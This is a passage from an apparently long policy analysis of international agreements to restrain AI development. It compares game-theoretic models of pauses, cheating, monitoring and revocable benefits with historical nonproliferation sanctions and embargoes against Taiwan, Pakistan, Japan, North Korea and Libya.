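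Gan's definition of a successful breakout includes taking a lead that proves temporary. In the underlying simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to coerce its rival.

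### Adding a benefit that a cheat can lose

No benefits change hands in Gan's game, where the only penalty is the rival's return to racing. The calculation below adds one, and is not Gan's. Suppose the follower receives a benefit worth b as long as it appears to comply, and loses it if caught. Let C, T and R stand for the cooperation, breakout and race payoffs (T no longer stands for years). Complying now gives C + b, an undetected breakout gives T + b, and a detected one still gives R. The chance of detection needed to deter is

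(T − C) / (T + b − R)

| Value of control | Benefit the cheat loses (b) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 26% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 8 | 2.4 | 32% |

A benefit worth 0.5, a fifth of the value of mutual restraint, lowers the detection probability needed by six percentage points. Doubling the value of control raises it by 18 points. Offsetting that increase would take a benefit worth 2.4, which is more than the 2.1 gained by cooperating instead of racing in that case. Revocable benefits can therefore make up for somewhat weak monitoring, but not for a recipient's strong desire for control.

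The benefit also extends the pause if the leader gives up little to supply it. If the leader gives up nothing to supply a benefit worth 0.5, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to about month 25.6. The extension disappears if the leader gives up about 0.32. If it gives up the full 0.5, the agreement cannot start, because the leader then gains too little from cooperating to cover the monitoring needed to keep the leader itself from cheating.

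A cash payment costs the leader as much as the follower receives, so in this version of the game a payment of any size shortens the agreement. Model access may do better, since serving one more customer usually costs much less than it would cost the follower to build its own model. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the leader would be using scarce chips to serve a rival, and the follower might value access less if it already has a decent model.

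Losing AI benefits may matter most as a deterrent where the threat to race isn't credible. Gan also runs the game with the catastrophe risks from the simulation, about 2% for a 36-month pause and 80% for a race. With a risk that high, the leader would rather leave a breakout unanswered than join a race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

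Cutting off chips or model access adds much less to the danger than restarting a race, so a leader might do it even when it would not race. But the cut-off would then be the only penalty the follower expects. With the original payoffs and a 32% chance of detection, the lost benefit would have to be worth 2.2 to deter the follower, almost as much as the 2.5 that mutual restraint is worth.

### How much winning can be worth

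Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, ask how tempting victory can become before an agreement breaks down. The guarantees are tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips. They could prove to other countries what a chip has been doing, or block uses that a treaty forbids. An appendix models the relationship between two powers that have signed such a treaty as a small game.

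Aarne and Petrie set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and give both defeat and catastrophe a value of zero. Once one side detects cheating, both race. The agreement is stable if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × the cheat's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as a cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep the chance well below that, since a cheater caught immediately has little better than even odds. The limit falls to 56% if winning is worth 2. If winning is worth 3, as in the previous section's example, the limit is 37%, and even immediate detection is not enough.

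The formula also gives a rough idea of what a revocable benefit could add. If the prize is worth 2 and the chance of winning is 60%, cheating is worth 1.08 and compliance 1, so a benefit of 0.08 would make them equal. If the prize is worth 3, the benefit would have to be 0.62. Benefits can again close a small gap, but the gap grows much faster than the prize.

Aarne and Petrie also give an incorrect shortcut. They write that the agreement is stable, whatever the cheat's odds, if the risk of catastrophe is above 1 divided by the value of winning. Their own inequality requires the risk to be above 1 minus that fraction. If winning is worth 1.5, the risk has to exceed about 33%, not 67%. If winning is worth 4, the risk has to exceed 75%, not 25%. The mistake matters most when the prize is large, because the shortcut then makes a fragile agreement look safe.

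Giving defeat the same value as catastrophe also makes the agreement look better than it should. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer conquest by other people to destruction by AI, which makes racing less frightening than their formula implies.

Their two kinds of treaty differ in how much a cheat can gain. Chips that only report violations leave both sides free to respond, so the cheat's advantage should stay small. Chips that block violations make cheating harder, but a state that finds a flaw can escape the rules while its rival remains bound by them, and would then be more likely to win.

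They also raise the possibility that the laggard would offer benefits to the leader. In their view, a leader with even an 80% chance of winning might still gain by signing an agreement, but one surer of victory might not, in which case the laggard could offer it concessions. The leader is often the state that gives up most by stopping, though most proposals assume that it has to offer the laggard benefits in return for restraint. A laggard can threaten to withdraw only the benefits it is able to provide.

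### Whether the risk of catastrophe restrains anyone

Most of these games assume that a state could gain by cheating on a partner that complies. Katzke and Futerman dispute this for superintelligence. They argue that, besides the risks of war and lost control already described, a race would concentrate power dangerously inside the winning state. In their view, a state that understands these dangers would rather hold back as long as its rival does. They call this a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each state needs to convince the other that it will choose restraint.

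Katzke and Futerman illustrate their model with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a state that races alone while the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will. They infer that verification need not be perfect, and they doubt that an agreement would need much enforcement. On this view, a threat to withdraw benefits would add little deterrence, since no informed state wants to cheat.

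Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on a state expecting a payoff of only 2 from racing alone. If it expects 12, it will cheat whatever the other state does. They offer good reasons for doubting the 12, but a government that is confident of controlling its own AI may not accept those reasons. They themselves describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. A state with those estimates would build it.

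Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite result. In Tan's game, a race is already under way and each player decides when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser equally, so it cancels out of each player's decision, leaving only the difference between coming first and coming second. A larger catastrophe does not slow the players down, and it widens what Tan calls the suicide region, the range of conditions in which players deploy even though the expected value of doing so is negative.

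The two arguments differ mainly in what a state expects its rival to do. Fear of disaster can support an agreement if the rival may stop, because stopping then reduces the risk, but holding back achieves little if the rival will deploy regardless. Tan contrasts the result with the model by Abraham and colleagues, where players choose before the race begins and a high enough risk makes mutual restraint stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation. Timing may thus matter as much as the size of the danger, since an agreement offered late has to overcome the expectation that everyone else is racing.

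Tan's cancellation is probably too simple, because it requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys, and a more careful developer could make its system safer. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the risk does depend on whether the winner raced or paused, and a sufficiently bad catastrophe leads both states to pause. With a less severe catastrophe, however, the laggard may race even though the leader pauses. One example is a leader that would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. When catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, this leader pauses and the laggard races, because racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is worth the danger to it. A laggard in this position is the natural target for a revocable benefit, since it is far enough behind to want help and the leader has already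 paused.

In Tan's model, sharing the prize works better than fear. If the winner must pass on a large enough part of its gains, coming second is no longer a disaster and the suicide region closes. Making developers privately liable for the damage can also close it. Roussel and colleagues' formula also suggests that reducing the winner's advantage helps. With two evenly matched states, lowering that advantage from 100% to 70% cuts the harm needed for a mutual pause from about 1.6 times the value of a safe win to about 0.8 times. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much larger chance of victory.

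But a laggard would collect its share of the prize only after the race, so the offer runs straight into the commitment problem.

### What chosen payoffs cannot show

Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The other models also use assumed payoffs, and modest changes in assumptions can reverse the results. In Gan's game, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause workable through month 31.8, while doubling it rules out the pause from the start. If the leader can expect 55% of the control in a contested race instead of half, the pause stops being workable at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the pause stops being workable at month 10.9. Figures like 32% detection or a gap of exactly 2 therefore illustrate how a deal could hold, but they are not a basis for drafting a treaty.

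The models are more reliable on the direction of an effect than on its size. In every case Gan examined that had a response window, growing compute shortened it. But models can also agree on a direction because they share an assumption. For example, they all treat a state as a single decision-maker, although Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party facing an election may not choose what is best for the country over decades. A cut-off of AI benefits that hurts exporters or hospitals could therefore affect a government's decision far more, or far less, than the loss to the country as a whole would suggest.

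The models also show only that an agreement can hold, not that states will reach one. In Gan's game, mutual racing remains stable even when mutual restraint would be stable too, and Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has the same two outcomes. The same payoffs could lead two governments to either outcome, depending on what each expects of the other. Providing benefits might help shift those expectations, since delivering them on time is some evidence of good faith. None of the games measures that effect, and a recipient could just as easily take generous chip sales as a sign that the provider is confident of winning anyway.

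## Statistics on sanctions and nuclear programmes

Since the late 1970s the United States has threatened to cut economic and military support to countries that try to build nuclear weapons. Dozens of governments have had to weigh that threat, so researchers can look for patterns in their responses, which nobody can yet do for AI. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) found that the threat deterred states from starting weapons programmes, but that sanctions did not stop programmes already under way.

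### What Miller measured

The study combines a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of US nonproliferation sanctions. Miller expects leaders to weigh the risk of sanctions before starting a programme, so the threat should work best on states that depend heavily on the United States and believe the threat. Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), measures dependence by trade with the United States, US economic and military aid, and the number of US troops stationed in the country.

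Before the mid-1970s a government had good reason to doubt the threat of US sanctions. Congress then wrote penalties into law, largely in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred most aid to countries that traded in uranium enrichment technology outside international safeguards, and the Glenn Amendment of 1977 did the same for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. From 1978 the United States also exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. A president who wanted to overlook a weapons programme now had to waive a penalty instead of simply doing nothing.

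Many states depended on the United States both before and after these laws, so Miller could test whether dependence began to matter once the threat was credible, and he found that it did. In a doctoral thesis from the same year, Miller (2014) concluded that this deterrent effect largely explains why fewer states have sought the bomb in recent decades. The raw counts are consistent with this conclusion, as nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher. The two later starters it names, Iran and Iraq, depended very little on the United States.

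Sanctions did much worse against programmes that already existed, succeeding in three of 22 cases, or 14%. The figure comes from Miller's book, which four scholars review in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), which also includes his reply. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, explains that imposed sanctions can still work on a government that misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before Congress acted and did not expect the penalty. Iraq, and for a time Iran, faced broader sanctions than they had expected.

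### Why the visible success rate is low

A threat can work well and still have a poor record. Suppose, for example, that 24 governments would each start a weapons programme if nobody threatened them. Sixteen depend on the United States and eight do not.

| Kind of state | Would start without a threat | Start despite the threat | Stop once under sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 16 | 2 | 1 |
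| Insulated | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 24 | 10 | 1 |

Of 24 states, 14 never start a nuclear programme and ten end up under sanctions. One of those ten gives in, so the visible success rate is 10%, but the policy keeps 15 of the 24 from having a programme. The difference is a selection effect, because the visible rate counts only the states that were sanctioned.

Now suppose the dependent states find the threat less believable, so ten of them start programmes instead of two, and nine of the ten stop when sanctions arrive. The visible success rate rises to 50%, because nine of the 18 sanctioned states stop, but nine states keep their programmes in both cases. A threat that governments believe in advance can therefore have a lower recorded success rate than one they doubt until sanctions arrive.

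However, the low rate doesn't prove that the threat works, because it would also be 10% if the 14 states that never started had never wanted a bomb. Miller's case therefore depends on how dependent states' behaviour changed after the laws passed, and most of the criticism concerns what else could explain that change.

### Other things that changed in the 1970s

Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, points out that at about the same time, exporting countries set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts trade in nuclear technology. States may have stopped trying because they could no longer buy what they needed. Miller replies that supply controls should have hindered every country, yet none firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s, while several others have. This is a good answer, but it shows only that supply controls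 cannot be the whole explanation.

Fuhrmann raises a similar problem with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It entered into force in 1970, so close to 1976 that statistics cannot easily separate the effects of the two changes. Miller notes that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty alone was not enough to stop new ones. In Miller's model, ratifying the treaty and depending on the United States each significantly reduce the odds that a state pursues the bomb.

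Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. In work with Jane Vaynman, Coe argues that the two superpowers cooperated to stop everybody from building nuclear weapons because, if Washington had let its allies build them, Moscow would have let its own allies do the same. Miller's reply mostly concerns how the US policy began and does not settle how much the threat's success depended on Moscow. That question matters for AI because recipients of AI benefits can also turn to a second supplier.

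Security guarantees are probably the most serious rival explanation. US troops count towards Miller's measure of dependence, but they also protect the host country, which may skip the bomb because it already feels safe rather than because it fears losing US protection. The timing supports Miller's explanation, since South Korea and Taiwan had American protection before 1976 and started programmes anyway. But the United States withdrew an army division from South Korea in 1971, so doubts about that protection may also explain the South Korean programme. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, gives American coercion of allies less credit than many analysts do, but also finds that an ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States was the most useful lever once a programme had begun.

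The evidence also has limits that no statistical method can remove. Only about two programmes have started since 1980, so the findings would be considerably different if even one dependent state had started one. Macdonald adds that the book infers what governments believed mainly from what they did, and Miller agrees that more evidence from inside those governments would have helped. A third reviewer, Jayita Sarkar, doubts that the United States applied the policy consistently, citing the waivers that let India keep receiving nuclear fuel after 1978. Miller concedes the exceptions but maintains that the United States threatened and used sanctions far more often after 1964 than before.

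Jacob (2023) is more optimistic about sanctions against existing programmes. Jacob studied Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran and found that sanctions sometimes played a significant part in ending programmes, by limiting their resources or changing the motives behind them. Because all four countries scaled back their programmes, this sample probably leans towards success, whereas Miller's list of sanctioned states leans towards failure.

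### Allies, adversaries and promises of relief

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that the outcome of economic pressure depends on whether the two states expect future conflict. An adversary worries that a concession today will strengthen its opponent and invite further demands, so it concedes little even when sanctions are costly. An ally worries less about both and concedes more, but governments are more reluctant to threaten allies, so they use sanctions most often against adversaries, which concede least.

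Drezner and Miller sort states differently, but their groups overlap heavily because the states that depended most on the United States were mostly its friends. Friendship may therefore explain part of Miller's result. A rival that depended heavily on American chips might still refuse to give in, because it would count the gain to the United States as a further loss to itself.

A threat also has to come with a believable promise not to punish a state that complies. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) argues that the United States has made that promise much less believable. Sanctions on Iraq continued after it dismantled its weapons programmes. Washington backed the air campaign that overthrew Libya's leader eight years after he gave up his weapons programmes, and it reimposed sanctions on Iran while Iran was complying with a nuclear deal. Miller suggests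 involving Congress earlier, so that more of its members have a stake in the bargain, and making sanctions relief prompt and substantial.

*The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) partly attributes the United States' difficulty in convincing other states that it will keep a deal to the collapse of agreement between its two parties. The Senate approved an arms treaty with Moscow by 93 votes in 1992, but the New START treaty of 2010 got only 71. A state may therefore expect the next president to abandon a deal even if it complies fully.

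Coe argues that American offers of rewards failed to sway France and Pakistan because both expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped their nuclear programmes. An AI provider whose companies are eager to sell has the same weakness, because a racing state can expect to keep the benefits even if it breaks its side of the bargain.

### What carries over to AI

Civilian nuclear energy is a useful precedent for a provider that wants to supply technology without helping the recipient race. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), states with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue the bomb, even though a reactor programme trains engineers and produces plutonium. Miller lists 28 states with energy programmes that never pursued it between 1945 and 2009. Energy programmes attract inspectors and intelligence agencies, and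 they give a country more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power plants, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

Access to a model hosted by its provider is like reactor fuel, since both require continuous supply. Chips are more like an enrichment plant, which keeps working after the seller leaves. In the 1970s the United States tried to stop exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to five countries, including Brazil and South Korea, and each time it blocked at least part of the sale or secured tighter safeguards. A similar AI policy would supply hosted models freely and be much more careful about exporting chips. It would not restrain every state, since seven of the 17 states that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009 had no nuclear energy programme at the time.

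Miller's findings also suggest that a provider should commit to the threat before a state starts racing, preferably by law, as Congress did, so that not carrying it out takes a deliberate decision. If a few states race anyway and the cut-off does not stop them, the threat may still have deterred others.

To deter nuclear programmes, Washington threatened to withdraw military aid, trade and, for some allies, protection against invasion. Losing access to a good AI model is a much smaller loss for most countries today, though it will grow as their economies come to rely on such models. A provider could also threaten to withdraw aid, trade or protection from states that don't restrain their AI development, but it would then be risking its alliances to enforce an AI agreement.

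### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear weapon protects its owner from invasion, even if other countries built theirs first, but it doesn't let the owner dominate others. A state that gave up its programme under American pressure could therefore reconsider later and still get most of the benefit, so the American threat only had to make waiting attractive. In a race for decisive strategic advantage, a state that waits may lose its chance permanently, so the threat of losing AI benefits has to outweigh the full value of winning.

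Many states were also content without a bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote a Brazilian navy minister who called building one "stupid" because "We have no threats." Such a government needs little deterring. Advanced AI is attractive even to states that face no threats, because it promises growth, medicines and profitable exports. And a state that feels safe today may not expect to stay safe if a rival gains a decisive lead.

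Nuclear programmes were slow, which gave sanctions time to work. Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and ten years later it was probably still a few years from a crude weapon. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a follower can overtake the leader within a year. Sanctions that took three years to cause economic harm would still have mattered to Iraq's programme, but in Gan's model they would take effect long after the breakout had succeeded.

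The leading AI states also rely less on any one provider than did the states Miller found easiest to deter. Anderson and colleagues show that competition weakens providers even in nuclear energy. Of the 33 foreign-built reactors whose construction began after 2000, the United States supplied four, while Russia and China together supplied 19. In 2014 the United States accepted Vietnam's non-binding statement that it would forgo enrichment, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell Vietnam reactors with fewer conditions.

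The United States still has most of the world's compute, so it has more leverage over smaller customers in AI than it now has in nuclear energy. But China has its own data centres and model developers, so it resembles the insulated states in Miller's data. It also expects conflict with the United States, which by Drezner's argument makes concessions still less likely. The nuclear statistics are a much better guide to countries such as Japan or South Korea, which depend on the United States for their security and much of their AI.

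## Four histories of states that faced the loss

Individual histories show how a government weighed a threatened loss better than Miller's statistics, which compare many governments at once. Taiwan gave up its nuclear weapons work under American pressure, while Pakistan continued its own despite repeated cuts in aid. Japan lost its American oil in July 1941 and went to war with the United States less than five months later. The fourth history covers Libya, North Korea and Iran, whose rulers had to judge whether compliance would leave them in power.

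### Taiwan gives way slowly

In the 1970s Taiwan relied on the United States for a defence treaty, weapons and much of its civilian nuclear industry, including reactor fuel. Losing the nuclear trade alone would have hurt Taiwan, because it was just starting to build nuclear power stations.

Taiwan feared China, which tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, told American officials that one attack could wipe out the island, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History*. American protection was also fading, because Washington wanted better relations with Beijing. The United States cut military aid from $30 million to $7 million a year in 1970 and reduced its troops on the island from about 8,000 to fewer than 1,000 by 1977. In 1975, Chiang's son and successor, Chiang Ching-kuo, asked President Ford to reaffirm the American promise to defend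 Taiwan. Ford expressed a "prudent regard" for the vital interests of Taiwan's people.

American intelligence analysts concluded in 1972 that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear bomb. They estimated that a research reactor bought from Canada could yield plutonium for two weapons a year, according to declassified documents collected in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007). The analysts doubted that Taiwan would carry out a test, which might provoke Beijing and would put American support at risk.

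The American threat became more specific over time. In November 1973 a visiting American team warned that Taiwan would endanger nuclear cooperation if it kept trying to buy a reprocessing plant. The foreign minister replied that Taiwan would "not be so foolish" as to jeopardise it. By 1976 Taiwan was negotiating with a Dutch firm for a reprocessing plant, and this time Washington also warned of harm to the security relationship.

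Early in 1977 an international inspector found an unmonitored exit through which operators could have removed fuel from the fuel pond of Taiwan's research reactor. The United States then told Taiwan to suspend the reactor's operation, hand over its plutonium and end all work on the nuclear fuel cycle. Chiang Ching-kuo accepted in April.

Each time, Taiwan complied with part of what Washington asked and kept some of the work going. In 1978 an American team found signs of a secret enrichment programme at a military research institute, and Chiang had to give a broader assurance. He complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". In 1987 engineers apparently began building hot cells, shielded rooms where they could have separated plutonium. The deputy director of the nuclear research institute, who was a CIA informant, told the Americans.

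The CIA took the informant and his family out of Taiwan in January 1988. The Reagan administration then used Chiang's death that month to press his reformist successor, Lee Teng-hui, according to ABC 17 News. Lee shut down the research reactor and promised in writing to end the work, fifteen years after the 1973 warning.

Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, attributes Taiwan's decision to give up the programme mainly to its dependence on the United States for security. He adds that secrecy helped, because Chiang could back down without the public knowing, and that Taiwan may have worried about angering Beijing. Dependence also allowed Washington to send its own inspection teams, which few governments would have admitted. Without those teams and the informant, Taiwan could have kept both the benefits and the programme.

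*Taiwan's Nuclear History* traces Taiwan's persistence to the same relationship. Taiwan risked losing American protection if it built a bomb, but it was already losing much of that protection while it complied. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have gone on despite the threat because it expected the Americans to abandon it whatever it did, or because it thought it could hide the work. Better monitoring would make the work harder to hide, but it would not change an expectation of abandonment.

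Hersman and Peters observe in *Nuclear U-Turns* that Taiwan reversed course mainly by giving up capabilities, and South Korea mainly by changing its intent. Some officials in Taiwan still wanted the option. In January 1979, soon after Washington announced it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan, one of them told a defence symposium that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". American pressure made the programme too hard to continue but did not remove the reason for wanting a bomb.

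### Pakistan keeps going

Pakistan had much less to lose. The United States quietly stopped development aid in September 1977 because Pakistan was buying a reprocessing plant from France. After France cancelled the sale, Washington prepared to resume aid in October 1978. The package was $37 million in development agreements and $40 million in food aid, with another $40 million under consideration, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

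Pakistan risked the loss because of the threat from India, which had defeated it in 1971 and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who began the weapons programme after the defeat, had said that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to get a bomb. General Zia-ul-Haq, who overthrew him in 1977, continued the programme. Zia's foreign minister told the Americans in 1978 that Pakistan had an "unfettered right to do what it wishes".

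The US threat to cut off aid was credible in the narrow sense that the Symington Amendment required it. By early 1979 American officials had convincing evidence that Pakistan was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant, which triggered the requirement. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher warned Zia in March, and Washington announced the suspension on 6 April.

But the officials who carried out the cut-off did not want to go further than the law required. They wanted Pakistan as a friend because Iran had just had a revolution and Afghanistan a Communist coup. When an American envoy asked Britain, France, West Germany and the Netherlands to take a harder line, he found "little enthusiasm". CIA analysts also thought that Libya or other Islamic countries might pay for the programme.

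The cut-off also came late. In January 1979, three months earlier, American intelligence judged that Pakistan had probably already acquired all the technology critical to running the enrichment plant. By the time the United States withdrew its money, the programme needed mostly time and engineering.

The officials closest to the problem doubted that any amount of aid Congress might approve would work. Ambassador Arthur Hummel thought export controls could only "buy time" and that Pakistan would stop only if somebody guaranteed its security against India. Two assistant secretaries of state proposed $290 million in economic and military aid, described in the documents as an "audacious buy-off", but their superior wanted to drop the idea. An interagency group concluded that sanctions alone would not change Zia's course and that any approach was unlikely to succeed. Two weeks after the cut-off,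 Hummel offered to restore aid if Pakistan kept enrichment to a research scale and opened any reprocessing to inspection, but the offer produced no agreement.

Washington had just cut off aid to Pakistan when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Washington then needed Pakistan, and President Carter offered $400 million. Zia dismissed the offer as "peanuts", partly because he also wanted a guarantee against an Indian attack. In 1981 the Reagan administration obtained a five-year waiver of the Symington Amendment from Congress, according to the National Security Archive. Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* reports that the administration also agreed to a $3.2 billion aid package over six years, or more than $500 million a year.

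The law behind the package (OpenJurist, *22 USC 2375*) justified security assistance by citing the Soviet presence in Afghanistan. American intelligence saw Pakistan step up its secret purchases in 1982, and the administration sent a former deputy director of the CIA to confront Zia. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes his visit as one of the cases in which other interests overrode nonproliferation. American officials also worried about a second cut-off, which one report warned might convince Pakistan it had "nothing further to lose" by building weapons or testing one.

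The Soviet army left Afghanistan in 1989. The following year President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and most aid stopped again. By then Pakistan could build a bomb, and it tested several in May 1998, about two weeks after India did.

The benefits at stake in 1979 were too small to deter Pakistan, but the aid of the 1980s was large, and Congress required that it end if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon. Pakistan did not test while the aid lasted, so the threat of losing it may have deterred testing, the one step that Washington was prepared to punish. Fear of India could also explain the restraint, since India's prime minister had said in 1979 that he would act at once to "smash" a Pakistani bomb. Either way, a provider that needs the recipient can enforce only a few limits, and the recipient will probably learn which ones.

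### Japan and the oil embargo

Japan could not fight without oil, and in 1941 it depended on a rival for most of its imports. The United States supplied about 80% of them, as Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”* reports. Japan used over 32 million barrels that year, up from about 21 million in 1931, and its navy in particular needed large reserves, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security forum.

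Japan's government believed its empire was at stake. It had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937, and it wanted a self-sufficient bloc that would include the oil of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Giving up that plan meant accepting that Japan would always depend on countries that opposed its conquests.

Washington increased pressure on Japan gradually. It let a commercial treaty lapse in January 1940 and restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal later that year, but kept selling most kinds of oil. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, had told the State Department that "if Japan's oil were shut off, she would go to war", in a passage quoted by the Mises Institute. The threat was credible enough to alarm American commanders. When Japan's leaders moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941, they seem not to have expected such a complete cut-off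 in response.

In late July the United States froze Japanese assets, and oil shipments stopped. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years. The navy's chief of staff told the emperor that it would last about 18 months in a war. According to a document at JACAR, a Japanese government archive, the war minister was urging students to economise in September because emergency supplies of fuel were limited.

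Washington would restore the oil only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew its troops from China and Indochina. In November Tokyo offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil. American officials drafted a three-month truce along similar lines but then dropped it. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December to keep the American fleet from interfering while it seized the oilfields to the south.

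A closing window is a period in which a state still has some hope of success if it acts, but will soon lose the chance. Suppose that seizing the oilfields is worth 100 to a government and failure is worth nothing. An attack now has a 30% chance of success, so it is worth 30. While the oil flows, the government's present position is worth 50 and its chance of success will be about the same next year, so it can wait. After an embargo, its present position will not last, and its chance of success will fall to 10% in a year. It can attack now, which is worth 30, attack in a year, which is worth 10, or accept the other side's terms. It attacks if those terms are worth 20 and gives in if they are worth 35.

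In this example, the embargo weakens the state and makes a later attack much less attractive. The state attacks anyway because waiting has become even less attractive and the provider's terms are too harsh. The same embargo would have produced a settlement if the provider had asked for less.

The political scientist Dale Copeland generalises this point in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). In his theory, heavy dependence on trade can favour peace when a state expects trade to continue, because it has a lot to lose by fighting, but it can favour war when the state expects trade to collapse, because war may look better than a slow loss of power. Copeland treats Japan as a leading case, because Japanese leaders lost confidence in foreign trade during the 1930s and then lost American oil altogether.

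The main difficulty with this explanation is that Japan's expectations depended partly on its own actions. Americans were cutting back trade because Japan was conquering its neighbours. Japan's officers had also long wanted economic self-sufficiency, and in early July 1941, before the embargo, the government resolved to push south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The embargo probably explains the timing of the attack much better than the conflict itself. Without it, Japan might have waited to see whether Germany defeated the Soviet Union.

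Historians also disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop the oil completely. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, started the embargo, and Roosevelt left it in place, apparently for fear of looking like an appeaser. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a longer American policy towards Japan. The defence analyst Jeffrey Record, quoted in the Star-Advertiser, thinks the economic campaign makes sense only as a way to weaken Japan before an inevitable war.

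If Record is right, the embargo was closer to denial than to punishment, and its failure to deter is weaker evidence about threats of revocation. If Acheson's office created it largely on its own, Japan never received a clear warning that it would lose all its oil if it made a specific move, so the threat could not have deterred it. On either account, the United States carried out a severe revocation without first making a well-defined threat.

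### Rulers who feared for their own survival

North Korea, Libya and Iran were each offered economic benefits for limiting a nuclear programme. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea was to get two power reactors, half a million tonnes of fuel oil a year and relief from sanctions in return for freezing its plutonium production. Libya wanted the United States to lift its sanctions. In its 2015 deal with six powers, Iran capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors, in return for renewed oil exports and access to frozen money.

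All three governments thought the United States might overthrow them. President George W. Bush called North Korea, Iran and Iraq an "axis of evil" in 2002 and invaded Iraq the next year. *Assessing the Net Effects of Sanctions on the Proliferation of Weapons* (Alexander 2012), a master's thesis on South Africa, Libya and Iraq, finds that sanctions can work, especially when they come with security assurances. Threats of regime change, by contrast, give leaders a reason to keep their weapons programmes.

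Nobody doubted that Washington would impose sanctions on these states, but it was unclear whether it would lift them. Miller's commentary for CNAS gives North Korea as one example. The nuclear freeze there held for eight years, but Washington repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, and North Korea began a secret enrichment programme.

The United States responded to that programme by suspending the fuel oil in November 2002. North Korea expelled international inspectors the following month, restarted its plutonium reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006. Of all the episodes here, this comes closest to revoking a benefit in response to cheating, and it ended the restraint on plutonium as well. The cut-off left North Korea with hardly anything to lose, but because it had already cheated, it is unclear whether continued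 oil would have kept it from a bomb.

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed in December 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. His nuclear programme had not got far, and many of its centrifuges were still in boxes. Accounts differ on how much sanctions and the invasion of Iraq nine months earlier each influenced his decision. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004. When Libyans rose against Gaddafi in 2011, NATO aircraft bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October.

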